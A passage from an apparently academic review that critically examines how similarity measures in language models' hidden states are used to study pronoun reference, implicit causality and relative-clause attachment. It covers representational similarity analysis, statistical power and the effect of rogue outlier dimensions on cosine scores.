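In this model, an effect of verb bias is significant if it is larger than chance would produce, assuming the scores vary independently apart from differences between noun pairs. A significant effect supports a claim about the average difference between these particular verbs in this network, but it does not show that other verbs would differ in the same way.

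How much this matters depends on how far verbs with the same type of bias differ from one another. Suppose that there are 123 verbs of each type and that their average similarity to the subject varies with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the difference between the two types is then at least

s × √(1/123 + 1/123) ≈ 0.128s

To pass the study's threshold of p = 0.005, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The effect of 0.009 for the subject would pass only if s were below about 0.025, the value it would have if verbs accounted for about a seventh of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The tables do not include the share that verbs account for. This estimate is rough because the unexplained variance is an average over all the layers, but it shows that the effect could easily be either reliable or an accident of the verbs chosen.

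The result for predictions is much safer. Even if verbs accounted for all the unexplained variance in surprisal, the contrast of 0.97 bits would still be more than seven standard errors from zero.

Davis and van Schijndel reported similar findings whether they split the verbs into two categories or used the exact bias scores. This favours the similarity result, because a graded relation between bias and similarity is harder to attribute to a few odd verbs. The two analyses differ, however, on the term for how the contrast grows with depth. Its p-value is below 0.001 with the exact scores but between 0.01 and 0.05 with the two categories, which misses the study's own threshold. Neither analysis includes a random effect for verbs.

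### Relative clauses: the predictions

For relative clauses, Davis and van Schijndel adapted materials from two experiments by Rohde and colleagues. One set had 112 fragments like "The man admires the agent of the rockers who". The other had 192 sentences like "The woman scolded the chef of the aristocrats who was" or "who were". In each pair of sentences, one main verb was object-biased ("scolded") and the other had no implicit-causality bias ("studied with"). Of the two nouns before "who", one was always singular and the other plural.

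Rohde and colleagues found that people read "was" faster after "scolded the chef of the aristocrats who" than after "studied with the chef of the aristocrats who". "Scolded" therefore makes it easier to attach the clause to the higher noun, "chef".

None of the models showed a significant effect of this kind. For the 112 fragments, the researchers took the 100 most probable next words, picked out the verbs, and calculated the share of the verbs' probability that went to singular forms. When the higher noun was singular, a human-like model should have favoured singular verbs more after an object-biased verb than after a neutral one. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 47% after neutral verbs and 46% after object-biased ones.

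The surprisal of "was" and "were" in the 192 sentences showed the same pattern. After neutral verbs, a form that agreed with the higher noun had on average 1.89 bits more surprisal than one that agreed with the lower noun. After object-biased verbs, the difference was 1.85 bits. GPT-2 XL strongly favoured the lower noun after both types of verb.

The change from 1.89 to 1.85 bits is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems, because its standard error, estimated from the regression's residual variance, is about 0.35 bits. The data are compatible with anything from a human-like reduction of about 0.7 bits, which would be nearly as large as the contrast for pronouns, to an increase of about 0.6. The pronoun experiment had 6,888 sentences and could detect much smaller effects than this one, which had 192.

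The paper also contains weak evidence that the verb affected GPT-2 XL's predictions. The model favoured the higher noun in 23% of the fragments with object-biased verbs but in only 9% of the others, which corresponds to 13 and 5 fragments out of 56. The difference is in the same direction as in humans, but it amounts to eight fragments, and the fragments are variations on only 14 original prompts. TransformerXL showed no such difference (25% against 27%), and the LSTMs never favoured the higher noun. The models strongly preferred the lower noun, but it is less clear that the verb had no influence on GPT-2 XL's predictions.

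### Relative clauses: the hidden states

In both Transformers, "who" was more similar to the higher noun after an object-biased verb, while its similarity to the lower noun did not change. The LSTMs did not show this effect.

In GPT-2 XL the increase was about 0.02 at layer 47. As with pronouns, this did not change which noun was closer. The lower noun was closer by about 0.07 after neutral verbs and by about 0.05 after object-biased ones. One might expect such a small difference to have little or no effect on the model's predictions.

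In TransformerXL, an object-biased main verb raised the similarity between the verb after "who" ("was" or "were") and the higher noun, whether or not the two agreed in number. In GPT-2 XL, it did so only when they agreed, as in "the chef of the aristocrats who was". Neither model showed an effect on similarity to the lower noun.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence for pronouns. In Davis and van Schijndel's regressions for "who", the term for how the contrast grows with depth has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 in both Transformers, above their threshold of 0.005. They base their claims on follow-up tests, which the supplementary tables do not include.

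The sentences also come from only 12 pairs of main verbs. Some neutral verbs, such as "studied with", contain an extra word, so the words after them are not in matching positions.

Davis and van Schijndel also reported a result about agreement rather than causality. In the early layers of both Transformers, "was" and "were" were more similar to the noun they agreed with. In TransformerXL's final layer, the verb was more similar to the lower noun even when it agreed with the higher one. In GPT-2 XL's final layers, neither noun was more similar to the verb. The researchers concluded that the final layers discard the models' information about attachment.

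The regression for TransformerXL suggests a different interpretation. After a neutral main verb, it predicts the following leads for the lower noun:

| | Verb agrees with lower noun | Verb agrees with higher noun | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.016 | −0.064 | 0.080 |
| Layer 18 | 0.147 | 0.076 | 0.071 |

At layer 18, the verb is more similar to the lower noun in both cases, as the researchers report. But agreement still changes the gap between the two nouns' similarity scores by 0.071, almost as much as at layer 1. The verb has become more similar to the nearby noun in general. By this estimate, TransformerXL's final layer still reflects agreement, but comparing raw scores hides this.

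In the regression for GPT-2 XL, the effect of agreement grows with depth, from about 0.02 at the start to 0.06 at layer 47. This is compatible with the observation that the effect vanishes in the final layers, because the regression fits a straight line through all 48 layers and would miss a sudden drop at the end. Such a drop could mean that the model discards the information, or it could come from a few coordinates that dominate the similarity score, which Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2.

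### The researchers' conclusions

Davis and van Schijndel argued from this mismatch that Transformers learn to distinguish verbs by implicit causality but use this distinction only for reference, not for syntax. In their view, the models fail to use abstract categories they have learned, which is a weakness of training a model only to predict the next word.

They cautioned that other similarity measures might reveal a distinction in the LSTMs that theirs had missed. They also suggested that the models may never have learned to attach relative clauses, in which case implicit causality would have nothing to influence. They added that if a model can learn implicit causality from text alone, this supports the view that the bias is part of language and does not require extra reasoning about the speaker's intentions.

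There is strong evidence that GPT-2 XL's pronoun predictions depend on the verb. Its hidden states may also reflect the verb's bias, but the analysis does not rule out that this result comes from the particular verbs chosen. The claim that the models do not use what they have learned has the weakest support, because it relies on small differences in similarity and on an experiment on predictions that could have missed a sizeable effect.

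### Later uses of the comparison

No published study appears to have repeated these similarity tests on a newer and larger model, for either pronouns or relative clauses. The closest later work is Schulz's conference abstract *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, which applies the method to a different contrast in BERT and its French counterpart, CamemBERT.

The sentences had the form "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", with 16 items in each language. English speakers tend to read "he" as the pilot, while French speakers tend to read the equivalent pronoun as the engineer. At each of the 12 layers, Schulz subtracted the pronoun's cosine similarity to the subject from its similarity to the object, and correlated the result with how often people chose the object. The correlation was 0.50 at layer 1, fell to −0.43 at layer 7, rose to between 0.71 and 0.75 at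 layers 9 to 11, and disappeared at layer 12.

The strong correlations in the upper layers combine data from the two languages. French speakers chose the object more often than English speakers. If CamemBERT's scores at a given layer also happened to favour the object more than BERT's, the correlation would be high even if neither model could distinguish between sentences within its own language. Such a gap could have many causes, because the models differ in training text and vocabulary as well as language. The correlation at layer 1, where the models have combined little context, gives some reason to suspect this problem. Reporting separate correlations for English and French would help to show whether it occurred.

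Schulz's result resembles the earlier one in that a pattern present in the upper-middle layers is absent from the last. By contrast, an older study, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), got its best results from layers near the top. It used similarity to choose a pronoun's antecedent from the nouns before it, after subtracting the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun because local syntax otherwise dominated the scores. At its best, the method chose correctly 52% to 57% of the time. The subtraction may account for some of the difference between the studies, because it removes part of what makes a word similar to its neighbours.

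Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, applied a similar comparison to whole passages of English novels, though not layer by layer. They measured the cosine similarity between each mention of a character, such as "Sarrasine" or "she", and the nearest earlier mention of the same character, and compared it with the similarity to mentions of other characters at a similar distance. In ModernBERT-large, a recent model of the same type as BERT, mentions of the same character were more similar than mentions of different characters. This difference grew with the distance between mentions, up to the limit of 300 tokens.

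This suggests that similarity can reflect reference over much longer stretches of text than "The mother amused the girl because she". But some mentions are names, and two occurrences of "Sarrasine" may be similar simply because they are the same word. Pronouns also differ in gender. The controlled sentences exclude both shortcuts, so the novels cannot replace them.

Other recent work has moved away from comparing a word with its candidate nouns. Jurayj and Rudman (2022), in *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, used distances between hidden states to study sentences that lead readers towards a wrong analysis, and found signs of ambiguity that did not show up in surprisal. For relative clauses, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* uses 32,640 sentences, compared with 192 in the earlier study. It measures how many independent directions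 the hidden states occupy, which does not show which noun a clause attaches to. For pronouns, Dang and colleagues alter the model's internal states to find the attention heads that select the antecedents.

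## What does comparing whole sets of sentences add?

Comparing "she" directly with "mother" can miss a noun that an attention head has copied in rotated form. Canonical correlation allows for rotation but needs far more sentences than these studies had. Representational similarity analysis also allows for rotation. The researcher compares pronouns with each other across sentences, rather than with nouns, and checks whether those with similar antecedents have similar hidden states. This method has no weights to fit, so a few hundred sentences can be enough.

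The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings but could not tell which unit of a model corresponded to which channel of a recording. A researcher can instead measure how far apart two stimuli are in the brain data and in the model, then compare the two distances without matching units to channels.

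### From vectors to a score

For pronouns, the analysis has four steps:

1. Collect the pronoun's hidden state at one layer from each of N sentences.
2. Compute the distance between every two of these hidden states. This gives N(N − 1)/2 distances, or 19,900 for 200 sentences.
3. Build a hypothesis model, which is a second set of vectors, one per sentence, that contain only what the pronoun is supposed to encode (for example, a vector for its antecedent). Compute all the distances between these.
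4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The score is high if pairs of sentences whose antecedents are close in meaning also have pronouns whose hidden states are close together. The two sets of vectors can have different numbers of coordinates, because the correlation uses only the distances within each set.

### An example with a rotated noun

Suppose that three sentences have these antecedents and other nouns:

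| Sentence | Antecedent | Other noun |
|---|---|---|
| A | doctor | king |
| B | nurse | doctor |
| C | king | nurse |

Suppose the vectors for the nouns "doctor", "nurse" and "king" are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). An attention head rotates each antecedent's vector by a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (−y, x), and copies the result into the pronoun's hidden state. If we ignore everything else in those hidden states, the pronouns' vectors are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0).

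The cosine between each pronoun and its antecedent is zero. In sentence A, the pronoun's vector is even identical to that of "king", the wrong noun. The distances between sentences (one minus the cosine) give a different picture:

| Pair of sentences | Pronouns | Antecedents | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

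The distances between the pronouns' vectors correlate perfectly with those between the antecedents' (1.0) and negatively with those between the other nouns' (−0.5). The analysis identifies the antecedent because rotating all the vectors together leaves the distances between them unchanged.

A real pronoun's hidden state also contains a lot that does not come from the antecedent. If that part is the same in every sentence, has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else, adding it halves all three distances but leaves the correlation at 1.0.

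Other changes to the vectors do alter the pattern. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two sets of vectors have the same dot products only if a rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. So an attention head that stretches the noun's vector in some directions, or drops most of its directions, will lower the score even if the noun can still be identified.

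Trained networks sometimes rotate what they store. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained Transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on an artificial task. Each network received three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new triple, and had to supply the third. The hidden state at the last position held the two new tokens in separate subspaces, and later layers rotated these when the pattern was ABA, so that the correct token ended up where the output layer would read it. A direct comparison between layers would be misleading in this case, though pronouns in ordinary text may work differently.

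### Verbs and pronouns in BERT

Lepori and McCoy applied the analysis to the last layer of BERT-base. Their hypothesis models used GloVe vectors, which represent a word by the same 300 numbers in every context. For each sentence, they joined the GloVe vector of the verb or pronoun to that of a noun. The noun was the grammatically related one (the subject or the antecedent), the other noun in the sentence, or a random noun from outside it.

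They generated between 1,826 and 1,869 usable sentences of each type from templates, drew 100 samples of 200 sentences, and used Spearman correlation both for the distances and for comparing them. These are the scores:

| | Related noun | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, prepositional phrase ("The doctors by the cars are ugly") | .524 | .478 | .440 |
| Verb, relative clause between subject and verb | .667 | .651 | .600 |
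| Reflexive ("himself") | .717 | .696 | .663 |
| Ordinary pronoun ("him") | .726 | .715 | .691 |

The related noun scored highest in every row, and the random noun scored lowest. For verbs, the other noun is closer to the verb than the subject is, so nearness cannot explain the subject's higher score. But the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model that gave more weight to the first noun would produce the same result.

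The pronoun sentences rule this out. The antecedent is the second noun in "The person believes that the politician loves himself", but the first when "him" replaces "himself". A model that favoured either position would give the antecedent the lower score in one of the two rows, unless something else outweighed that preference.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of how much position matters. The second noun's score is .021 higher than the first's with "himself" and .011 lower with "him". If being the antecedent and coming second each add a fixed amount to a noun's score, and those amounts are the same in both constructions, then being the antecedent adds .016 and coming second adds .005. Lepori and McCoy advise against comparing scores across rows because the sentences differ in structure, so these figures are only a guide.

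Every difference within a row passed a sign test at p < .001, but this is weaker evidence than the p-values suggest, because the test treats the 100 samples as independent. All of them come from the same corpus of fewer than 1,900 sentences, and each sentence appears in about 11 samples. Drawing 1,000 samples would make the p-values smaller without adding any new sentences. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) develops a bootstrap, a method based on repeated resampling, to estimate whether a result would hold for new stimuli. For template sentences, the bootstrap should resample the nouns as well as the sentences, because the same nouns recur throughout the corpus.

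### Reading the scores

The absolute values mean little, since even a noun that is not in the sentence scores .440. All three hypothesis models contain the verb's vector, and BERT presumably gives "is" and "are" quite different hidden states. Any model that separates sentences with "is" from sentences with "are" will therefore correlate with BERT, whatever noun it includes.

Another of Lepori and McCoy's experiments supports this explanation. When they compared BERT's vector for a whole sentence with hypothesis models that contained a single word and no shared part, a random verb scored close to zero, while the sentence's main verb scored between .218 and .313.

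Baselines can be high for other reasons too. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, compared distances between sentence vectors with differences between the sentences' parse trees. On their more lenient measure of tree similarity, the last layer of BERT-large scored .16, an untrained copy of the network scored .12, and simple word counts scored .18. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, included a baseline that sorted words into random groups, and likewise recommend interpreting the correlations only relative to one another.

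The differences within a row are more informative. They show that the related noun describes the hidden states better than the other noun does, but not that BERT has discarded the other noun. The other noun's gain over the random noun is between 45% and 76% of the related noun's gain. Some of this gain may come from grammatical number. Both nouns in a verb sentence always match the verb in number, and if the random noun often did not, it would score lower for that reason alone. Number does not affect the comparison between the subject and the other noun in this way.

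A similar mixture appears outside BERT. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to individual attention heads to test whether a head's output reflects a token's abstract role or the token itself. Some heads mainly matched the pattern expected for roles but also showed traces of the pattern expected for tokens.

It is also tempting to read a gap of .011 as a sign that BERT barely registers the antecedent. The size of a gap depends on how much of the distance between hidden states the antecedent accounts for, which may have little to do with how reliably the model encodes it. Squared distances add up over directions at right angles to each other. Suppose that the antecedent contributes 5% of the squared distance and unrelated information contributes the other 95%, with the same relative spread. The correlation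 between the total and the antecedent's part is then

0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.05

even if the antecedent could be read off perfectly from its own directions.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a network learned to report an easy feature and a hard feature of its input and got both right on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Under representational similarity analysis, the network looked almost the same as networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard one. The similarity score therefore can't show whether a small gap for pronouns means that BERT encodes the antecedent accurately or that it keeps only a trace too faint for any later computation to rely on.

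### Why trained classifiers failed on the same sentences

Lepori and McCoy also tried a more common method. They gave a logistic regression classifier the GloVe vector of one word from the sentence, joined to BERT's hidden state for the verb, and trained it to decide whether the word was the verb's subject. It was right 83.2% of the time on sentences with prepositional phrases, but always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time, because five of the six words tested in each sentence are not the subject. The classifier found only 0.3% of the subjects. Classifiers for the other noun and for antecedents also did no better than always answering "no".

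Lepori and McCoy suggest that classifiers are poorly suited to the question because a hidden state may contain information about every word in the sentence to some degree. There is a simpler explanation in the design of the classifier. Let g be the word's vector and b the verb's hidden state. Logistic regression computes

score = u·g + v·b + c

where training sets u, v and c, and it answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The word and the hidden state contribute separately, so the classifier has no way to check whether they match.

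Take "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and "The cars by the doctors are ugly", with hidden states b₁ and b₂ for "are". A correct classifier must give positive scores to "doctors" with b₁ and "cars" with b₂, and negative scores to "cars" with b₁ and "doctors" with b₂. The two positive scores add up to

u·doctors + u·cars + v·b₁ + v·b₂ + 2c

and so do the two negative ones. No number is both positive and negative, so the classifier must get at least one of the four cases wrong, even if BERT's hidden state for "are" encodes the subject perfectly. The failure therefore reveals nothing about BERT. A classifier that multiplies the two vectors, with a score such as g·Mb for a learned matrix M, could in principle solve the task.

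### From one layer to a profile

Lepori and McCoy's results come from a single layer, so they don't show how similarity varies across layers. Chrupała and Alishahi's results do, but for the syntax of whole sentences. They represented each of 2,002 English sentences by the hidden state of the special token BERT places at the start. To measure how similar two parse trees were, they removed the words and counted the fragments the trees shared.

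In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the match with syntax peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the measure, and then declined. The best layer scored .32, twice the last layer's score. On a stricter measure, which gives more weight to large shared fragments, the best layer scored .18 and the last scored .03.

If pronouns follow the same pattern, Lepori and McCoy picked a layer where the gaps were already shrinking. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It compares the hidden states of language models with two hypotheses, one based on the meaning of the input and one based only on the word to be predicted. The match with the second hypothesis was generally strongest near the output, while structure based on meaning could still be visible in earlier layers. BERT's last layer is used to predict masked words, so it may mostly separate "is" from "are" and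 reflect the subject less.

No published study appears to have run Lepori and McCoy's comparison at every layer, but a study of numbers offers a suitable design. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tests whether models treat the step from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100 as a boundary between categories. It compares the hidden states at each layer with five hypotheses about the distances between numbers. It tests significance with 10,000 permutations per layer and corrects for the number of layers. Each permutation shuffles the items rather than the individual distances. This matters because distances that share an item are not independent. With 200 sentences, for example, each sentence contributes to 199 of the 19,900 distances.

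The same design would suit implicit causality. For fragments like "The mother amused the girl because she", one hypothesis model would contain the subject and another the object, and the subject's lead should be larger after "amused" than after "applauded". Davis and van Schijndel's materials have 14 sentences with "she" for each verb, which give 91 distances, so a researcher could compute a lead for each of the 246 verbs at each layer and treat the verb as the unit of evidence. Each lead would be noisy with so few sentences per verb, so adding more nouns would help.

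### When the sentences are symmetrical

Two networks can encode the same information equally well and still differ in the distances between their hidden states. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth attribute some of these differences to symmetry in the stimuli. In their simplest example, four artificial neurons encode a direction on a circle, and their preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds less the further the stimulus is from its preferred direction, and does not respond beyond 90 degrees.

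Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not change what the neurons encode, because a suitable readout can still recover the stimulus exactly. But it changes the similarities between responses. For two stimuli 90 degrees apart, the dot product of the responses is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. The distances between the lists of four responses also change, because turning the preferred directions is not equivalent to rotating those lists as vectors.

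They found the same effect in 1,000 networks trained to reproduce rotated images of a handwritten character. The similarity between two images depended on the angle at which a network's preferred directions had settled (a correlation of .76), but the quality of the reproduction did not (.03). With a fixed tuning width, the effect shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows, although training can leave only a few neurons with distinct functions.

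Template sentences have a symmetry of their own, although Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth did not test language. If every noun fills every slot equally often, swapping "nurse" and "king" throughout the corpus leaves the corpus unchanged. Suppose the network in the earlier example used the vector for "king" to mark "nurse" as the antecedent, and the vector for "nurse" to mark "king". Each antecedent would still have its own vector, so a later layer could identify it just as easily. But the distances between pronouns would be 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, while the corresponding distances between antecedents are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The Spearman correlation would fall from 1 to −1.

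BERT is unlikely to have such a code, because it was trained on ordinary text, in which doctors and nurses appear in similar contexts and kings do not. It is more plausible that BERT stores one noun in a form that resembles GloVe and the other in a form that does not. The first would then score higher even if both were equally easy to recover. For verbs, this could explain why the subject scores higher. For pronouns, swapping "himself" and "him" partly guards against this problem, provided that the form depends on the noun's position in the sentence.

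Such differences also have sources other than symmetry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, but the correlation between their similarity matrices can vary unpredictably. These correlations reliably reflect what the networks compute only when further constraints leave one possible similarity matrix.

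One safeguard for template sentences is to add a hypothesis model that does not depend on what the nouns mean. It sets the distance between two sentences to 0 if they have the same antecedent and to 1 otherwise, so exchanging the codes for "nurse" and "king" does not affect it. Lepori and McCoy preferred GloVe to this kind of coding because GloVe gives graded distances. But if the antecedent led under both this model and GloVe, the result would be harder to explain by how BERT happens to store each noun.

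## Can a handful of dimensions produce the result?

In many language models, a few coordinates out of hundreds determine most of the similarity between two hidden states. These few can make a pronoun seem to move towards one noun when the other coordinates show no such change, or hide a change that the others do show. Nobody appears to have checked whether either happened in Davis and van Schijndel's experiments.

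### Why unrelated words look alike

If hidden states pointed in all directions equally often, the average cosine similarity between those of randomly paired words would be near zero. In many models the average is much higher, because the vectors cluster around a common direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel measured it with 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. The average similarity was 0.885 in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per hidden state. It was 0.981 in layer 11 of XLNet, a Transformer that learns to predict words in many different orders.

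Random pairs also have high similarity in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models, including several from the Qwen3 family. In the layers where each model's languages overlapped most, the average similarity of random pairs was between 0.86 and 0.99.

To find the source of the high scores, Timkey and van Schijndel split cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

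cos(x, y) = x₁y₁/(|x||y|) + x₂y₂/(|x||y|) + … + x_Dy_D/(|x||y|)

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, and one large coordinate can outweigh all the others. For x = (1, 0, 0, 50) and y = (0, 1, 0, 50), the first three terms are zero and the last is 2500/2501, so the cosine is 0.9996, but it would be 0 without the last coordinate.

Davis and van Schijndel used Pearson correlation, which does not prevent one large coordinate from dominating the similarity. It subtracts each vector's own average, here 12.75, which leaves 37.25 in the last coordinate and about −12 in the others, so the correlation is still 0.9995. Removing the outlier would require subtracting that coordinate's average over many words instead.

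Cosine and correlation also give similar results on real data. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared ways of scoring sentence similarity across 19 models and seven datasets. Replacing cosine with correlation never changed the agreement with human labels by more than 0.0002.

### Rogue dimensions in four models

Timkey and van Schijndel call coordinates that dominate similarity in this way rogue dimensions. They ranked the coordinates by their average contribution to the similarity of random pairs, removed the top ones, and scored every pair again. The squared correlation between the old and new scores, r², shows how much of the variation in the original scores the remaining coordinates can account for. These are some of their results (RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more training):

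| | Average similarity | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 0.351 | 0.736 | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 0.275 | 0.809 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
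| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates contributes 88% of the average similarity. The other 767 account for less than 5% of the variation in the original scores. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the rest average about −0.08.

The paper also lists r² after removing five coordinates, but these values are the same as those for removing three in every layer of all four Transformers. This is probably an error, so only the figures for removing one and three coordinates are safe to use.

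These figures may overstate the problem for pronouns. The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between first tokens is above 0.99, compared with 0.623 between tokens elsewhere. Some of the variation among random pairs therefore comes from a few unusual tokens. In "The mother amused the girl because she", the words "mother", "girl" and "she" are neither punctuation nor the first word, so their similarity scores may depend less on these dimensions.

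Removing five coordinates lowered the average similarity to 0.25 or less in every layer of the four models. The similarity that remains may have another cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports anisotropy in models of images and sound, studies it in untrained layers, and traces it to the attention mechanism itself.

### Constant and variable outliers

A large coordinate does different kinds of damage depending on whether it varies. Suppose that it has the same value c in every hidden state, that the other coordinates always form a vector of length r, and that s is the cosine between two words on those other coordinates alone. The full cosine is then

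(r²s + c²) / (r² + c²)

This raises every score and multiplies every difference between scores by r²/(r² + c²), but leaves their order unchanged. If c is three times r, a similarity contrast of 0.02 in the other coordinates becomes 0.002. The random variation between sentences shrinks by the same factor, so a significance test within that layer gives the same result.

Comparing layers is riskier because if c grows with depth, the contrast shrinks even if the other coordinates separate the nouns just as well. A regression that pools all layers, as Davis and van Schijndel's did, compares these smaller effects with noise from layers where the scores vary more.

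A variable outlier can create a contrast from nothing. Suppose that the hidden states are (1, 0, 0, t) for "she", (0, 1, 0, 4) for "mother" and (0, 0, 1, 1) for "girl". The three words have nothing in common except the last coordinate. If t is 2 after "amused" and 1 after "applauded", the cosines are:

| | she–mother | she–girl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "amused" | 0.868 | 0.632 | 0.235 |
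| After "applauded" | 0.686 | 0.500 | 0.186 |

The similarity contrast is about 0.05, several times the 0.01 estimated for GPT-2 XL, even though the verb changed only the size of one coordinate that all three words share. Without that coordinate, all four scores are zero.

Swapping the nouns would reveal this artefact if "mother" had the larger value because of the word itself. But rogue dimensions also depend on a token's position, and the subject always comes before the object. If the larger value came from the earlier position, it would stay with the subject after the swap, and the contrast would remain. For the artefact to remain after averaging over 246 verbs, t would also have to differ systematically between subject-biased and object-biased verbs. It might, for instance if the two groups differ in frequency or number of tokens, but no one has measured this.

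Variable outliers can also hide a real contrast by adding noise unrelated to the verb. GPT-2 has both types of outlier. At layer 6, three coordinates supply 74% of the average similarity, but the other coordinates still account for 68% of the variation, so the three large ones are mostly constant. At layer 12, the other coordinates account for only 23% of the variation, so most of it comes from the large ones.

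### Do predictions depend on these dimensions?

A score dominated by three coordinates might still be informative if the model's predictions depended mainly on the same three. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate similarity had very little effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Removing a dominant coordinate often changed predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its share of the similarity.

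Later work shows that such coordinates can together have a large effect on next-word prediction. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates in the last layer that have extreme values for at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Setting all of them to zero lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model and from 49.2% to 41.8% in a Llama model. Doing so made almost no difference in OPT and Gemma. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

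The two results are compatible. Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates singly, so others could have compensated, and they examined older and smaller models.

Macocco and colleagues also found that, in most of the models, these coordinates raise the probability of frequent words such as "the". Two last-layer hidden states may therefore score as similar partly because the model gives a common word high probability after both, whether or not one refers to the other.

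### The repairs and what they cost

Standardisation gives every coordinate the same weight. The researcher computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate over a sample of text, and replaces each value x with (x − μ)/σ. This removes a constant outlier and shrinks a variable one to the scale of the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found this the most reliable correction when they compared the models' scores with human ratings of word similarity. It improved agreement in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT.

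Standardisation has two drawbacks: it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain mostly noise, and its result depends on the sample of text. Subtracting only the mean avoids the enlargement, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much.

Another repair subtracts the mean and then removes the directions along which the vectors vary most, known as the top principal components. The researcher has to choose how many to remove, and some may contain useful information. Parupudi removed ten from each model. In nine models with strongly concentrated variance, average agreement between cosine and human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it fell by 0.014. Removing ten random directions made little difference in the nine concentrated models, so the improvement depended on which directions were removed. For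 the final layer of GPT-2, however, Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing top components did not significantly improve agreement with human ratings, however many they removed.

Holmström and colleagues found that two components contained 98% of the variance in some layers of Qwen3 and other models. A classifier restricted to those two components could not identify which language a token came from, but one given only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. A similarity score that mostly reflects the top two components would miss this distinction between languages.

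Spearman correlation compares ranks and needs no sample of text. It is 0.5 for x and y in the earlier example because they have only four coordinates. When two vectors have D coordinates, a coordinate that ranks highest in both contributes about 3/D to the correlation, or 0.002 for GPT-2 XL. Converting values to ranks discards all information about their size. Timkey and van Schijndel found that using ranks improved agreement with human ratings in every layer they tested, though often by less than standardisation did.

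*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead corrects the scores. At each layer, it estimates m, the average similarity between unrelated questions, and converts each cosine to (cos − m)/(1 − m). In several Qwen models, m exceeds 0.90. If the outlier is constant and unrelated texts have no similarity on the other coordinates, m equals c²/(r² + c²) and the correction recovers s exactly. The correction cannot remove the effect of an outlier that varies.

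The effect of a correction such as standardisation can vary by model and set of sentences, so researchers need to check it in each case. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) correlated cosine scores before and after standardisation. Most of the correlations were above 0.85, but the correlation for Llama 2 on one set of English sentences was 0.65. For pronouns, the simplest safeguard is to report the contrast with raw, standardised and ranked coordinates. If the contrast appears only in the raw scores, a few coordinates probably produced it.

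### Did rogue dimensions hide agreement in the final layers?

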